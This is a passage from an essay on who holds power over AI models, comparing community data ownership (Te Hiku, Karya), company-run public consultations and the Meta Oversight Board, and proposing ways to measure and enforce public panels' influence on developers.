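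Te Hiku's arrangement, which gives a community a right to refuse, is close to what Agarwal and colleagues propose for local text. Karya, the Indian organization working with Anthropic on local tests, instead gives individuals a share of the money. It pays people in villages well above local wages to produce data, and pays them again if it resells the data.

A community's right to withhold its data works only if companies can't get that data elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on a large amount of audio from the internet, including many hours of Māori, and Te Hiku complained that nobody had asked the Māori people. Withholding data can also hurt the community itself. If Jordanian charities keep all their bereavement advice private, a Jordanian widow who asks an AI for help will get advice that reflects American customs.

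Someone also has to speak for each community, and the people who run a local archive may be older, more often male or more traditional than the people it describes. If the widow's in-laws decide which accounts of mourning go into the collection, local ownership strengthens their position against hers.

A community that writes the tests has a different kind of influence, because it can reveal failures without handing over its private records. For example, Indian farmers and lawyers could help write the questions in Anthropic's project with Karya. But a test constrains the company only if a bad score has consequences. If Anthropic can release a model that fails, the people who wrote the questions have provided useful information but left the decision to the company.

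### Who holds which power

The table compares the main cases. In the government column, the companies and officials have not disclosed how they divide the first two tasks.

| Power | OpenAI's consultation | Anthropic's consultation | UAE and Estonian versions | InstructGPT ratings | Te Hiku's speech data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prompts | OpenAI | Participants, within Anthropic's question | OpenAI and the government | OpenAI, using customers' and contractors' prompts | Te Hiku |
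| Writing the candidate responses | OpenAI, using its models | Participants, who wrote statements | OpenAI and the government | OpenAI's models | None needed |
| Selecting participants | OpenAI | Anthropic and its partner | No public panel announced | OpenAI | Te Hiku |
| Pooling their views | OpenAI | Polis, then Anthropic | The government speaks for the public | OpenAI | Te Hiku |
| Vetoing changes | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, and the government as customer | OpenAI | Te Hiku, over its own data |
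| Hearing complaints | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and the government | OpenAI | Te Hiku, which answers to five tribes |

Communities have less control over the systems that reach more people. Māori speakers have the most complete control, but over a small collection and a specialized system. ChatGPT reaches far more people, but ordinary users cannot collectively stop or require a change to it in any of these cases.

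The bottom row matters most to the widow, since she will probably never be on a panel. If she complains, the company that made the model decides whether she has a point. European privacy law gave people a regulator to approach about Meta's use of their posts, but that covers their data, not the advice a chatbot gives them. A company can promise in advance to obey an outside body, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. The board, created in 2020, can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it depends on Meta's money, and its broader policy recommendations don't bind the company.

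### How to recognize real power

A high rate of adopted proposals is weak evidence that the public influences the correction, because a company will readily adopt what it already wanted. Cases where the public and the company disagree show more clearly who decides.

To identify disagreements with a panel, a developer's staff could write down their preferred rule on each subject before the consultation and give the list to an outside auditor. Suppose a Jordanian panel then makes 100 proposals, 80 of which match the staff's list, and the company adopts those 80 and 2 of the other 20. The company can report that it accepted 82% of the proposals, but a better measure of the panel's power is the acceptance rate for the 20 that differed from the staff's list, which was only 10%.

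Some subjects would have to be exempt from the panel's decisions. Few people would want a panel to authorize help with torture, and a common minimum of human rights would limit Jordanians as it limits everyone else. The developer should list these exemptions beforehand, because if it can add one after seeing a proposal it dislikes, the panel's decisions bind it only when it agrees with them.

The panel then has to approve the adopted wording, and the model has to change. Auditors could give the old and new versions of the model the same messages about grief, work and marriage, and ask Jordanians who weren't on the panel to compare the replies. They should report widows' answers separately, because a national majority could otherwise use its new power over the model to make it less useful to the people who most need a second opinion.

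There should also be a way to check that a refusal has taken effect. If a community withdraws its data, it should be able to confirm that the next model was trained without that data. If a panel rejects a new default for Jordan, the old one should stay in place until the two sides agree, even if that delays a release. And when the widow complains that a reply assumed her brothers-in-law would decide for her, someone outside the company should be able to uphold the complaint, set a date for the repair, and test the model again on that date.
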